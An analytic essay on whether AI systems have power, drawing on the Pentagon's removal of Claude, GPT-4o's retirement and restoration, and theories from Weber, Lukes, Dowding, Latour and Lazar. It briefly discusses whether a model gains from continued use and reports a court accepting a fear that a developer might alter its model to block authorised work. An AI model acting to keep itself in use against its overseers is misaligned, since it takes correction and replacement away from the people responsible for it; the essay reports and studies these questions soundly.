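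Some users did not try hard to leave. Pentagon staff who were still building workflows with Claude put off replacing it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Most people would hesitate to rebuild their work around a new product if they thought the old one might soon return. Officials and contractors also had to choose between moving fully to a rival and withdrawing in a way that would let them return quickly.

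### Seven months

Hegseth's six-month deadline for removing Claude passed on 27 August with Claude still in use. That day Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation and the government-wide ban, and found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and that designation was before a different court, so the Pentagon continued removing Claude.

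On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

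The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline, also cites several people who said the military was still using Claude the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Some of them said the military used it through Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Perhaps Palantir had added rival models to Maven by the summer, but some users kept going back to Claude.

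The evidence that the Pentagon has finished removing Claude is its own statement, which a spokesperson repeated to the trade publication MeriTalk. Even if Claude is gone, much of its work presumably remains, because staff used Claude Code widely to write software, which can keep running without Claude.

The most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts were both wrong for the department as a whole, although some individual systems may still take as long to certify as Saunders expected. The forecasts mattered at the time because a commander who believed in March that leaving would take 18 months had a much stronger case for an exemption than one who expected it to take six months.

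The Pentagon has not explained why it missed the deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it difficult to remove quickly, and the Reuters report also cites users' reluctance. The users who kept Claude in place mostly wanted to get their work done. Neither report attributes any of the delay to Claude's own actions. Anthropic doesn't seem to have obstructed the move either, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

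### How much of the delay was dependence?

Other parts of the government stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and then on 2 March its staff received instructions to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

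All of them were obeying the same President about the same company's products. The most likely explanation for the difference is that few of the civilian agencies had built much around Claude. Many had probably got it through the cheap deals of August 2025, so they had had about six months to form habits. However, the court's list shows only when agencies switched Claude off, not how much work they lost, and acting quickly may have badly disrupted some of them.

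The Pentagon's seven months may be a poor measure of its dependence, because its leaders may not have been in a hurry. Lin concluded that they had no real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports cited in her ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Leaders who believed that Claude might fail them in battle would be unlikely to adopt another model from the same company.

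The appeals court took the Pentagon's fear more seriously. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority accepted the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the military considered authorised. The majority also held that the supply chain risk label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions were no defence.

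If Lin is right, seven months is roughly how long an institution takes to leave a supplier that annoys it, and a truly frightened institution could leave faster. This is a good objection, but it weakens only the seven-month figure. A frightened Pentagon could have switched Claude off in March, as the Treasury did, but its analysts would then have had to do without it during a war. The size of that loss is a better measure of the Pentagon's dependence than the seven months it spent avoiding it.

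The threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that the military really did depend on Anthropic. An institution has most to fear from a supplier it can't replace, so a company can be both essential and a danger. Anthropic could hold out over two contract clauses partly because the military needed what it sold. Lin thought it inconsistent to call the company essential one week and a danger the next, and it may well be inconsistent as evidence about sabotage.

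### Leaving Claude without leaving AI

The Pentagon was able to leave Anthropic because it could turn to other suppliers. While the lawsuits continued, it signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because any model can fall behind its rivals. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

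Michael was defending his own policy, and in March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael and the contractor could both be right, since the companies released several new models in between. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it lets him do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. He blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where he can't build agents or connect a model to his inbox. He would probably have had much the same complaint if the platform had offered Claude.

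The Pentagon also had time to prepare. It kept using Claude for months while it certified and tested the replacements, and the model kept working because Anthropic had no way to turn it off. Customers who use a model through its developer's online service may not have this overlap. The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted about 18 days, far less time than the Pentagon needed to bring in rivals. A firm that had built its work around that model would have had to wait or use whatever else it already had.

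None of this reduced the Pentagon's reliance on AI. Another official told Vincent that he refuses to see his staff's work unless they have run it through AI at least once, because he wants to force them to learn. The Pentagon replaced one AI system with another, as if the benefits agency had switched scoring models instead of rehiring its assessors. Only the few people who went back to Excel in March returned to an older way of working, and they seem to have done so because they had nothing better.

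The Pentagon may also go back to Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and on 18 November the government asked the court to refuse. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the same court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But Trump met Amodei twice around the end of September and praised him warmly, so the staff who planned for a return may have been sensible to do so.

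### When a better model is no substitute

An alternative helps only if it offers what people valued in the original. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

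Many of these users found it hard to switch because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, which was warm and often flattering. By the usual measures switching should have been easy, since the replacement was more capable at most tasks, appeared in the same window and needed no recertification. According to Emerson, a better model did not help because no other model could satisfy someone whose goal was to talk to GPT-4o. The Pentagon, by contrast, wanted its intelligence sorted, which several companies could do.

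The protest worked because scattered users acted together and OpenAI wanted their subscriptions, a reason Emerson would also have recognised. GPT-4o took no part in the decisions to withdraw it and bring it back. It still had influence by any reasonable standard, because its users' dependence on it was enough to make a large company reverse a product decision in days.

That hold did not last for enough people. By February, users had had six months to try other models, and so few still wanted the old one that the company was willing to disappoint them. But in a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 per cent is still hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them probably adapted within a week or two, while others may have lost something they relied on every day. Their protests show that they minded, but not how much worse off they were, because a complaint from someone who is merely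 fond of a chatbot can look much like one from someone who can't cope without it.

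## Does power require intention?

Neither Claude nor GPT-4o did anything to keep its position, yet each affected what a large organisation did. Some theorists would call that power, while others insist that power requires a will or an intention. Nearly all of them were writing about people, so applying their definitions to the benefits agency's model takes some interpretation.

### Getting one's way

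Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The original German is closer to "even against resistance", so power doesn't require anyone to resist. A minister whose officials always agree with her has power if she could get her way over their objections. Weber added that the probability can rest on any basis, which would include the kind of dependence Emerson described.

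The software company fits this definition. It has power over the agency if it could make the agency pay more despite the managers' objections, even if it has never raised its price. The model does not fit because it has no will to carry out.

Bertrand Russell, in *The Forms of Power*, defined power more briefly as "the production of intended effects". This makes power a matter of degree. If two people want similar things, and one gets everything the other gets and more, the first has more power. But the comparison often fails. Russell gave the example of two artists who both want to paint well and be rich. If one succeeds only at painting and the other only at getting rich, he thought there was no way to say which had more power.

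The model fails Russell's test more completely than either artist because it has no intended effects. The managers cut the backlog and the company won a contract, as each intended, so both have some power in Russell's sense.

The American sociologist Dennis Wrong modified Russell's definition, describing power as the capacity of some persons to affect others in ways they both intend and foresee. Under this definition, people can have power they are not using, but software cannot have power because it is not a person. Wrong also recognised that power is difficult to infer from anticipated reactions. When the agency's manager dropped the plan to interview people with chronic pain because the model could not score interviews, nobody had intended this effect, and the company may never have heard of it. However much it mattered to claimants, it was not an exercise of power by Wrong's definition.

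In *Power and Luck*, Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund (2005) object to this kind of restriction. Investors who move their money may put people out of work, or give them work, without knowing these people exist. Lukes and Haglund ask whether someone's power is really limited to the effects she knows about.

The agency's software updates raise the same problem. Suppose an update lowers the scores for back pain. The company foresaw this effect if it tested the update and released it anyway, but not if it skipped the tests. Under a definition that requires foresight, a company that skips the tests therefore has less power than one that runs them, although the same claimants lose the same money. That seems wrong, especially if we talk about power in order to keep watch on those who have it.

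Still, Russell and Wrong had a reason to insist on intention. A skier who accidentally starts an avalanche may affect more people than the mayor does that year, but it would be odd to call the skier more powerful. If every side effect counted as power, the word would no longer distinguish people who can achieve what they intend from people who affect others by accident.

### Abilities, resources and whisky

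The political theorist Peter Morriss avoided some of these problems by treating power as a capacity. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, first published in 1987, he warned against equating a power with its exercise or with the resources that give rise to it. An unopened bottle of whisky, for example, has the power to intoxicate. That power is different from somebody getting drunk, which is its exercise, and from the alcohol, which is the resource that gives rise to it.

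People often make the second mistake when they measure political power by counting money or votes. Morriss pointed out that we can't tell how much a resource is worth without knowing how other people will react to it. Votes are spread evenly across a democracy, for instance, but this makes citizens equally powerful only if politicians care much more about votes than donations.

Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that measuring power by resources is not a fallacy if one measures them relative to each other. The power of money, for example, depends on how much other people have. The agency illustrates both points. An auditor who measured only the model's accuracy would get the same result before and after the dismissals. The auditor would find the change in the agency's position by comparing the number of claims with the number of people able to read them.

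Morriss also distinguished ability from what he called "ableness", which depends on circumstances as well as skill. The thirty-four dismissed assessors still have the skill to judge disability claims, but they cannot judge the agency's claims because they no longer work there. The six who remain have the skill and the files but too little time. The agency can therefore lose the power to decide claims for itself even if no assessor has become worse at the job.

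On this account, the model has power if power is simply the capacity to bring about effects, which whisky also has. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats abilities as only one kind of power, alongside dispositions, and philosophers usually reserve abilities for agents. A glass is disposed to break when dropped, but it is not able to break in the way that a pianist is able to play. The model's tendency to give a certain claim a low score looks more like the glass's fragility than the pianist's skill.

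Morriss asked why we need a concept of power and found three uses for it, as Lukes reports in *Nobody to shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2008), a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward. The first is practical, because people want to know what they and others can bring about. For example, the philosopher Brian Barry remarked that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. The second is moral, because people want to know whom to hold responsible. The third is to evaluate societies by asking how far citizens are free from the power of others and able to meet their own needs.

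Counting the model's capacity as power is useful for practical purposes. A charity that helps people with their claims needs to know that the score almost entirely determines whether a claim succeeds, and it may learn which phrases in a medical report raise the score. Counting it as power is much less useful for moral purposes, because blaming the model would achieve nothing. Someone evaluating the system as a whole would look mainly at the claimants, who have less control over whether they get an income than they had when a person read their files.

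### Inaction and unnoticed beliefs

Lukes takes a position between Wrong and Morriss. He thinks only agents can have power, but they need not intend its effects or even do anything. Lukes and Haglund point out that the United States showed its power by declining to ratify the Kyoto agreement on climate change. Since everyone is failing to do countless things at any moment, they say a failure to act shows power only if the action was feasible and people could reasonably hold the agent responsible for not taking it.

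The agency's managers meet this condition if they leave the model running without checking how it handles back pain cases, since they could have sampled a few hundred files. The model may also ignore a surgeon's letter, but nobody designed it to read letters and it could not have done otherwise, so this is not a failure to act in the same sense.

Lukes describes three dimensions of power. The first is winning an open conflict, and the second is keeping an issue off the agenda. The third is shaping what people believe and want in ways that work against their interests, so that no conflict arises. This third kind is hard to observe, and according to Lukes, one has to infer it by asking what people would have thought if nobody had exercised it.

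Claimants with chronic pain might notice that the agency refuses nearly everyone like them, conclude that they aren't really disabled, and stop applying. The refusal rate would then fall, fewer people would appeal, and the managers might believe the system is working better.

One way to tell this apart from claimants simply learning the rules is to look at what people do when control relaxes, as Lukes did. Low-caste Indians who had seemed to accept the caste system converted to other religions in large numbers when they had the chance, which suggests that they had not accepted it as fully as it appeared. The agency could try something similar by returning one region to human assessors for six months and telling people there about the change. If many more people with chronic pain applied, and assessors found that they qualified, their earlier decision not to apply was probably not a free one.

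Lukes and Haglund also deny that power must satisfy its holder's wants. A judge who declares a company bankrupt uses a power that comes from legal rules, and her own wishes about the company are supposed to be irrelevant. This may be the best argument in the literature for attributing power to something without wants. The agency's rule of paying claims with high scores gives the model's output a similar official effect, and the model has even less of a personal stake in the outcome than the most impartial judge.

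But the model fails a different condition. Lukes holds that agents have power only when they could act otherwise, and that someone with no choice just passes on the dictates of the structure around them. A judge can interpret the rules differently or resign, but the model will give a claim a different score only if somebody changes the claim or the software. Lazar also requires an ability to do otherwise, though he thinks some AI systems have it. Lukes admits that people will often disagree about who could have acted otherwise, but a simple scoring model is an easier case than most.

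### Is the model merely lucky?

A person can regularly get what she wants without having any power. In "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", an essay that Lukes and Haglund discuss at length, Barry defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. An actor is more powerful when it can be decisive against a wider range of opposition. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

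Invented figures for the software company show how luck and power can change. The company wants the agency to renew its contract. Before the dismissals, managers who like the model renew with probability 0.8 if the company does nothing and 0.9 if it makes an effort. For managers who dislike the model, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. With friendly managers, the company is very likely to get its renewal, but almost all of this is luck.

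After the dismissals, even hostile managers have few alternatives. They now renew with probability 0.5 if the company does nothing, and 0.9 if it refuses to support a gradual changeover. The company's luck with these managers has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, and its decisiveness from 0.1 to 0.4.

Dowding measures power as an actor's chance of getting what it wants by acting, averaged over all the preferences other people might have. Suppose friendly and hostile managers are equally likely, and the company's chance of success stays at 0.9 with friendly managers but rises from 0.2 to 0.9 with hostile ones. Its power then rises from (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 to (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.90. A company that had dealt only with friendly managers might not notice the increase.

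Dowding also argues that some groups are "systematically lucky", meaning that the way society works gets them what they want without their having to act. His main example is capitalists, who benefit from politicians' reluctance to try anything like socialism. He proposes testing whether a group has power by seeing if it can respond when its interests come under attack. If it can't, it was only lucky.

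The model has neither power nor systematic luck. It fails Dowding's test for power because it could not respond if the managers decided to remove it. Its position resembles systematic luck, since the agency keeps it year after year and it never has to do anything to stay. But Barry and Dowding both define luck in terms of getting what one wants, and the model wants nothing.

Perhaps an outcome can be good for something that has no wants. Drought is bad for a tree, even though, as far as we know, trees have no preferences. Lukes and Haglund also regard interests as more fundamental than wants, and think it would be odd to call someone who always loses powerful. If being in use were good for the model in the way water is good for a tree, one could say the model gains from the agency's dependence.

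The company benefits from the agency's dependence, but it is hard to see what the model would gain. A tree withers without water, whereas the model consists of the same numbers whether the agency runs it a thousand times a day or leaves it on a disk. Counting continued use as success, much as a biologist might count copies of a gene, could be a convenient way to describe which models spread. But one could equally well count retirement as success, and no fact about the model would show which choice was right.

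The answer would be different for a system with goals. The travel agent mentioned earlier aims to get trips booked. If the firm closes its travel desk and sends every request to the agent, the agent may achieve its goal more often without having done anything to cause this. It would then be lucky in Barry's sense, and perhaps systematically lucky.

Lukes and Haglund reject the idea of systematic luck. They think it explains nothing and makes advantages look arbitrary by ignoring how they came about. Scandinavian countries distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that capitalists' power depends partly on political choices. The model likewise gained its position because managers bought it, dismissed most of the assessors, and made a rule about high scores.

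Lukes and Haglund also cite the economist Brian Arthur, who identified four mechanisms that can entrench a technology. All four could operate at the agency. It has already paid the set-up costs, and its remaining staff have learned to work with the scores. If other agencies adopt the same model, they can all share forms and data more easily. Managers who expect the model to stay have no reason to train anyone to replace it, which makes it more likely to stay.

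"Luck" is a poor name for a process like this, and Lukes and Haglund are right that the explanation should include history. But each step could be a sensible decision by someone who had no wish to entrench the model, so the process is not evidence that anyone has been exercising power. Dowding is right that the history may not contain a powerful person who wanted this outcome.

Dowding's distinction between luck and power can also depend on a small difference. He counts giving people information as one way to exercise power, so the company gets its renewal by luck if the managers already know that leaving would be slow and expensive, but through power if a salesman has to tell them.

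### Nobody to shoot

In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says he would lose his job if he refused, and that his orders come from the bank. He has heard that the bank gets its own orders from the East. "Maybe there's nobody to shoot," he says. Hayward and Lukes end their dialogue with this scene because they disagree about whether the farmer is subject to anyone's power.

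Their main example is housing in American cities. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new homes in the United States, but less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. By 2008 no federal agency openly discriminated in this way. But the earlier policy had given many white families an interest in protecting the value of homes in white suburbs, and local control over taxes and building helped them do so. Poorer Black families still had fewer places to live, although many of the people now keeping them out were only trying to protect their savings.

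Hayward still counts this as power. She thinks students of power should study any constraint on freedom that is significant, unequal and open to change, even if nobody in particular is to blame for it. On her view, laws and institutions can therefore have power over people. Hayward (2006), *On power and responsibility*, proposes judging such arrangements by how far they allow the people they affect to reshape them.

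Lukes accepts that structures limit people but reserves the word "power" for agents who could make a difference. He worries that powerful people will otherwise escape responsibility by blaming the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first to respond. Warren Evans, a Michigan sheriff, ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests for help. His decision suggests that the rules left officials more room to act than some of them claimed.

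Hayward replies that Lukes's approach also lets people evade responsibility. If only blameworthy people have power, everyone who benefits from an unfair arrangement can say that nobody intended it and leave it as it is. Following the philosopher Iris Young, she argues that people who contribute to such an arrangement share a political responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing wrong.

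A claimant with a low score could have much the same conversation as Steinbeck's farmer. The assessor tells her the score determines the outcome, the manager says the budget pays for only six assessors, and the company says it only supplies an estimate. Lukes would ask what each of them could have done differently. The assessor may be nearly powerless, but the manager could at least have a sample of refused claims reopened. Hayward would also examine the whole arrangement, including the budget, the payment rule and the contract. The model is part of that arrangement, and the arrangement can have power over the claimant even if the model, like the tractor, is not an agent.

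In *Re-structuring Power* (2010), Stephen Bates argues that neither Lukes nor Hayward has an adequate account of what a structure is, and that each approach leaves some cases unexplained.

### Do things act?

Two French sociologists went further than Hayward and described objects and animals as actors. In a 1986 study, Michel Callon followed three researchers who wanted to find out whether they could farm scallops in the bay of Saint-Brieuc. The researchers persuaded local fishermen, who wanted to protect their livelihood, and other scientists, who wanted knowledge, that both groups first needed to know whether scallop larvae would attach themselves to artificial collectors. This made the researchers' project what Callon calls an "obligatory passage point", something others must go through to get what they want.

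Callon deliberately used the same vocabulary for the larvae as for the people. The researchers had to win over both, but the larvae largely stopped attaching themselves, and some fishermen caught the scallops the researchers were trying to protect.

The agency's scoring system is an obligatory passage point too. The claimant who wants an income, the assessor who wants to clear a queue and the minister who wants to control costs all have to go through it. Callon's concept describes this position well and requires no assumptions about motives. However, the researchers he studied worked hard to make themselves indispensable, whereas the scoring system was given its position by the agency's managers.

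Bruno Latour held that anything that makes a difference to what happens counts as an actor. A speed bump counts because it slows drivers down even when no police officer is there. Latour also argued that power is a result of what other people do, not a possession that explains why they do it. A general's order achieves nothing until soldiers carry it out. On this view, Morriss's unused capacity is not power, and the model matters because the assessors and the payment office pass its scores along every day.

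In *agency redefined*, a message to an academic mailing list, Martin Packer (2008) reads Latour as saying that structures always need people or things to assemble and maintain them. Packer gives flu as an example of agency without consciousness, because it can kill him.

Critics object that calling anything that has effects an actor erases the difference between acting and having effects. Flu and a kidnapper can both keep a person away from work for a week. The person's family can bargain with the kidnapper, and a court can punish him, but flu doesn't respond to offers or threats. Someone who calls both of them actors will still need another word for this difference to tell when bargaining or punishment could work.

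Latour could answer that he was advising researchers to trace what makes a difference before deciding who matters. That is good advice for investigating a case like Horizon, because an inquiry that looked only at people's intentions would have had trouble explaining why the Dalmellington branch appeared to be £24,000 short. But after finding that the software caused the apparent shortfall, investigators would still want to know who could have corrected it.

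### Which disagreements matter?

| Theorist | What power requires | Does the agency's model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weber | A will that can prevail, even against resistance | No |
| Russell | Intended effects | No |
| Wrong | A person's capacity for intended and foreseen effects | No |
| Morriss | A capacity to bring about effects, used or not | Yes, for practical purposes |
| Barry | An ability to move outcomes towards what one wants | No, and it isn't lucky either |
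| Dowding | An ability to get what one wants by acting, whatever others prefer | No, and it isn't lucky either |
| Lukes | An agent that could act otherwise | No, but the managers and the company do |
| Hayward | A significant, unequal and changeable constraint on people | The arrangement does, and the model is part of it |
| Callon | A position that others must pass through | Yes |
| Latour | Other people's actions, which produce power | Only while people act on its scores |

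Some of these disagreements are about words. Russell would deny that the model has power and Morriss would say it does, but both would expect the same claimants to lose money after a bad update. Dowding (2008), in *Agency and structure*, makes a similar point about the dispute between Hayward and Lukes. He thinks that accounts of structures and accounts of agents can describe the same world without contradicting each other, and that the choice between them reveals whom the speaker wants to hold responsible.

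Other disagreements lead to different predictions. Dowding's test is who can respond to a challenge, which suggests that an agency trying to remove its model should expect opposition from the company and from staff who like the product, but not from the model. The Pentagon's experience fits this. Anthropic went to court and some users were slow to comply, while Claude did nothing, as far as anyone has reported. Lukes's third dimension implies that if the scores have changed what assessors think a deserving claim looks like, assessors will keep refusing some people with bad backs for a while after the agency switches the model off.

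The choice of definition also affects blame. Suppose the company releases its update without testing it, and several hundred people lose their benefits. By Russell's or Wrong's definition, the company did not exercise power over them, though it may still have been negligent. Lukes would say it did exercise power, because it could easily have run the tests. Hayward would agree that the company was at fault, but she would also ask why one untested update could deprive so many people of their income, and expect ministers and voters to do something about it.

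## Is the influence the system's own, or does it belong to the people behind it?

When a claimant loses her disability benefit after an untested update to an AI model, the power over her may belong to the company and the agency that use the model as a tool, or to the model itself. It may also belong to no one, if the contract, the budget and the payment rule together produced the decision. The answer affects whom she should complain to and what she can ask them to change.

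### One tool, two users

Lazar accepts that many systems are only tools. If software merely applies rules that people wrote, or if its designers or users have effective control over it, those people hold the power.

More than one party can hold power through the same tool. Suppose an agency uses a company's system to score claims and pays every claim that scores 60 or more. If a claim scores 62, the company could stop the payment with an update that lowers the score to 58, and the agency could stop it by raising the cut-off to 65. Each has power over the claimant without needing the other's consent, even if she has never heard of the company.

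Lazar's example of a developer's share of influence is COMPAS, a Northpointe program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe's chief executive could influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, anyone seeking that influence had to go through legislatures and courts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer can also have leverage through its contract, even if it cannot alter a model after installation.

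A legal right to switch a system off may not give people effective control, which requires the practical ability to do so. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams and used an algorithm to assign A-level grades. *The Digital Gorilla* recounts how the algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools because of their schools' past results. After a public outcry, the government dropped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments.

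The government could do this because it had teachers who knew the students. The benefits agency's managers have the same right to drop their model, but six assessors could not make all the decisions it now makes. An institution can therefore lose much of its effective control over a system by losing the alternatives to it, even if staff can still turn it off.

### Lazar's three conditions

A system doesn't automatically gain power of its own when people lose effective control of it. Under Lazar's rough test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could do otherwise, and no other agent has effective control over A. The test doesn't require A to be conscious or capable of moral judgement.

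The benefits model substantially affects claimants and may be partly outside the managers' control, though the company can still retrain it. The hardest condition to apply to software is that it could do otherwise. A program that always gives the same output for the same input seems to have no alternatives, but if determinism rules out alternatives for machines, it might rule them out for people too.

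List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests a way round this problem that builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining and predicting something's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. This works well for people but not for volcanoes. List points out that such an explanation assumes the agent had several options and chose between them in light of its goals. If we need this kind of explanation to make sense of a system, we have good reason to think it has real options when we describe it as an agent, even if its circuits are deterministic.

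By this standard, the benefits model could not have done otherwise. Saying that it considered a score of 58 and preferred 62 adds nothing to the explanation the calculation already gives. A chess program comes closer to meeting this standard. An opponent who knows nothing about its code can predict that it will protect its queen, because losing the queen would make winning less likely.

Lazar calls ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. Critics reply that a language model produces statistically likely text and may answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it, so its answers are poor evidence of stable beliefs. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's counterargument that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so whether it has any is largely an empirical question. List does not claim that any current system has free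 will.

Whether anyone has effective control over a chatbot depends on what they are trying to control. OpenAI employees don't approve each GPT-4o reply before the user reads it, but the company could withdraw the model from everyone. Similarly, a newspaper columnist decides what to write, but the paper's owner can cancel the column. If a chatbot could have replied differently, it may have some power within a conversation, while the company keeps power over the product.

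### Agents without ambition

An agent need not be human. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that an intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. We can predict, for example, that someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen will go there. Dennett holds that anything we can usefully predict in this way, across a wide range of behaviour, is an agent by definition, while List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency.

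List and Philip Pettit have argued that firms, courts and states can be agents too. Economists explain a firm's actions by its goals and information, much as they explain a person's. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because calling them one would explain nothing. If List and Pettit are right, "the people behind the model" include a company whose goals may differ from those of anyone who works there.

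The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses an even less demanding idea of agency. He and Jeff Sanders judge agency by how far a system interacts with its surroundings, operates autonomously and adapts, without requiring beliefs or desires. Floridi argues that current AI systems have a new form of agency without human-like intelligence.

None of these definitions implies a desire for power. A chess program may have the goal of winning without wanting its owner to renew the licence or enter it for another tournament. On Floridi's account, an agent may not want anything. Showing that an AI system wants power would require evidence about its particular goals, which calling it an agent does not provide.

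Some philosophers reject even this limited kind of agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) discusses Manuel Velasquez's objection that a company's actions always originate in its members, so the company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. It also cites Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that current language models are agents because they think an agent must maintain its own boundaries and have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, as living things do. If they are right, current language models have no power of their own in Lazar's sense, though people could still be just as dependent on these models.

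### Roads, calendars and traffic lights

*The Digital Gorilla* avoids the dispute about beliefs and desires by asking how others treat a system. It counts something as a societal actor if others must orient their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions or actions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. The paper compares AI systems to corporations, which people came to treat as actors because doing so was practical, not because they thought corporations had souls. One of its examples is a bank that freezes an account in response to a fraud detection system.

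The benefits model meets this criterion, but many other things also force people to adapt. Drivers plan journeys around the road network and cannot easily bypass it. Schools, employers and tax offices organise their work around the calendar, and anyone who ignored it would soon be in trouble. The requirement about outputs excludes both, because a road produces nothing that drivers treat as a decision, and people treat today's date as a fact rather than a decision.

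A traffic light on a timer is harder to exclude because it seems to meet the whole criterion. Drivers plan around it, treat a red light as an instruction and cannot legally ignore it. But few people would call it an actor with power of its own.

The paper's reasons for excluding markets do not exclude the traffic light. It argues that a market emerges from many participants' decentralised choices, whereas an AI system has identifiable boundaries and produces separate outputs that people can contest. A traffic light also has identifiable boundaries and separate outputs. The paper adds that nobody can hold a market responsible for a specific decision. But it says that AI systems cannot explain themselves or promise reform, and that their legitimacy comes entirely from the people and institutions that use them. AI systems may therefore not differ much from markets in whether they can be held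 responsible.

A defender of the criterion could point to other qualities that the paper attributes to AI actors and that a timer lacks, such as being opaque and combining information from vast numbers of sources. These qualities make the benefits model harder to supervise than a traffic light, but they do not show that the influence is its own. The criterion is more useful for finding influence than for identifying who or what holds the power. It could still help a regulator decide which systems to inspect, including ones that nobody would call intelligent.

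### An update that nobody wanted

Sometimes no person seems to have chosen the outcome. Suppose the software company has three directors, who will release an update only if it has passed enough tests, is lawful and suits the agency's staff. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Enough tests? | Lawful? | Suits the staff? | Would release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
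| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the update even though all three directors think it should hold it back. List cites formal results about such cases to show that a group's views and actions can differ from those of its members. He treats the company as an agent in its own right.

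Something similar can happen between organisations. The company may assume the agency's assessors will catch bad scores, while the managers assume the company tests its updates. The ministry may assume both are right when it sets the agency's budget. Each controls part of the process, but none of them has decided to refuse people with bad backs.

Hayward would say the whole arrangement has power over these claimants. Lazar agrees that social structures affect people's lives and often determine who has power over whom, but he reserves "power over" for a relation between agents. He thinks we need the term for that relation because no other concept describes it, while other concepts can describe how a structure affects people's prospects.

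Even when nobody chose an outcome, somebody may have been able to prevent it. Any director could have blocked the update by changing one yes vote to no, though this would have meant voting against their honest opinion. The directors could also have agreed to take a final vote on the update as a whole. The agency's managers could have checked a sample of refusals. The power may therefore seem to belong to nobody mainly because several people had some of it and none used it.

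### Power that nobody uses

Pettit and others in the republican tradition of political philosophy argue that unused power can be objectionable in itself. Their classic example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do much as he likes, but only as long as the master allows it. Pettit says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain of the other's choices.

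The political theorist Frank Lovett also objects to uncontrolled power. He thinks public rules reduce domination even if powerful people wrote them, because everyone else can then make plans and has less need to curry favour. On this account, claimants have a complaint if the company can lower their scores whenever it likes without answering to anyone, even if it hasn't yet done so.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that an automated system cannot dominate anyone because it has no will. They see this as a reason to automate some official decisions. A claimant gains nothing by flattering a scoring model, whereas a human assessor may be in a bad mood or expect gratitude.

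They admit that a system can carry out the will of the people who control it, as a bank's lending software may serve the bankers' interests. Automation would reduce domination only if citizens had an equal say over the officials who introduce it and could contest its decisions, and if the system used only considerations that everyone could accept. The benefits agency doesn't meet these conditions if claimants can't challenge their scores or find out what affects them.

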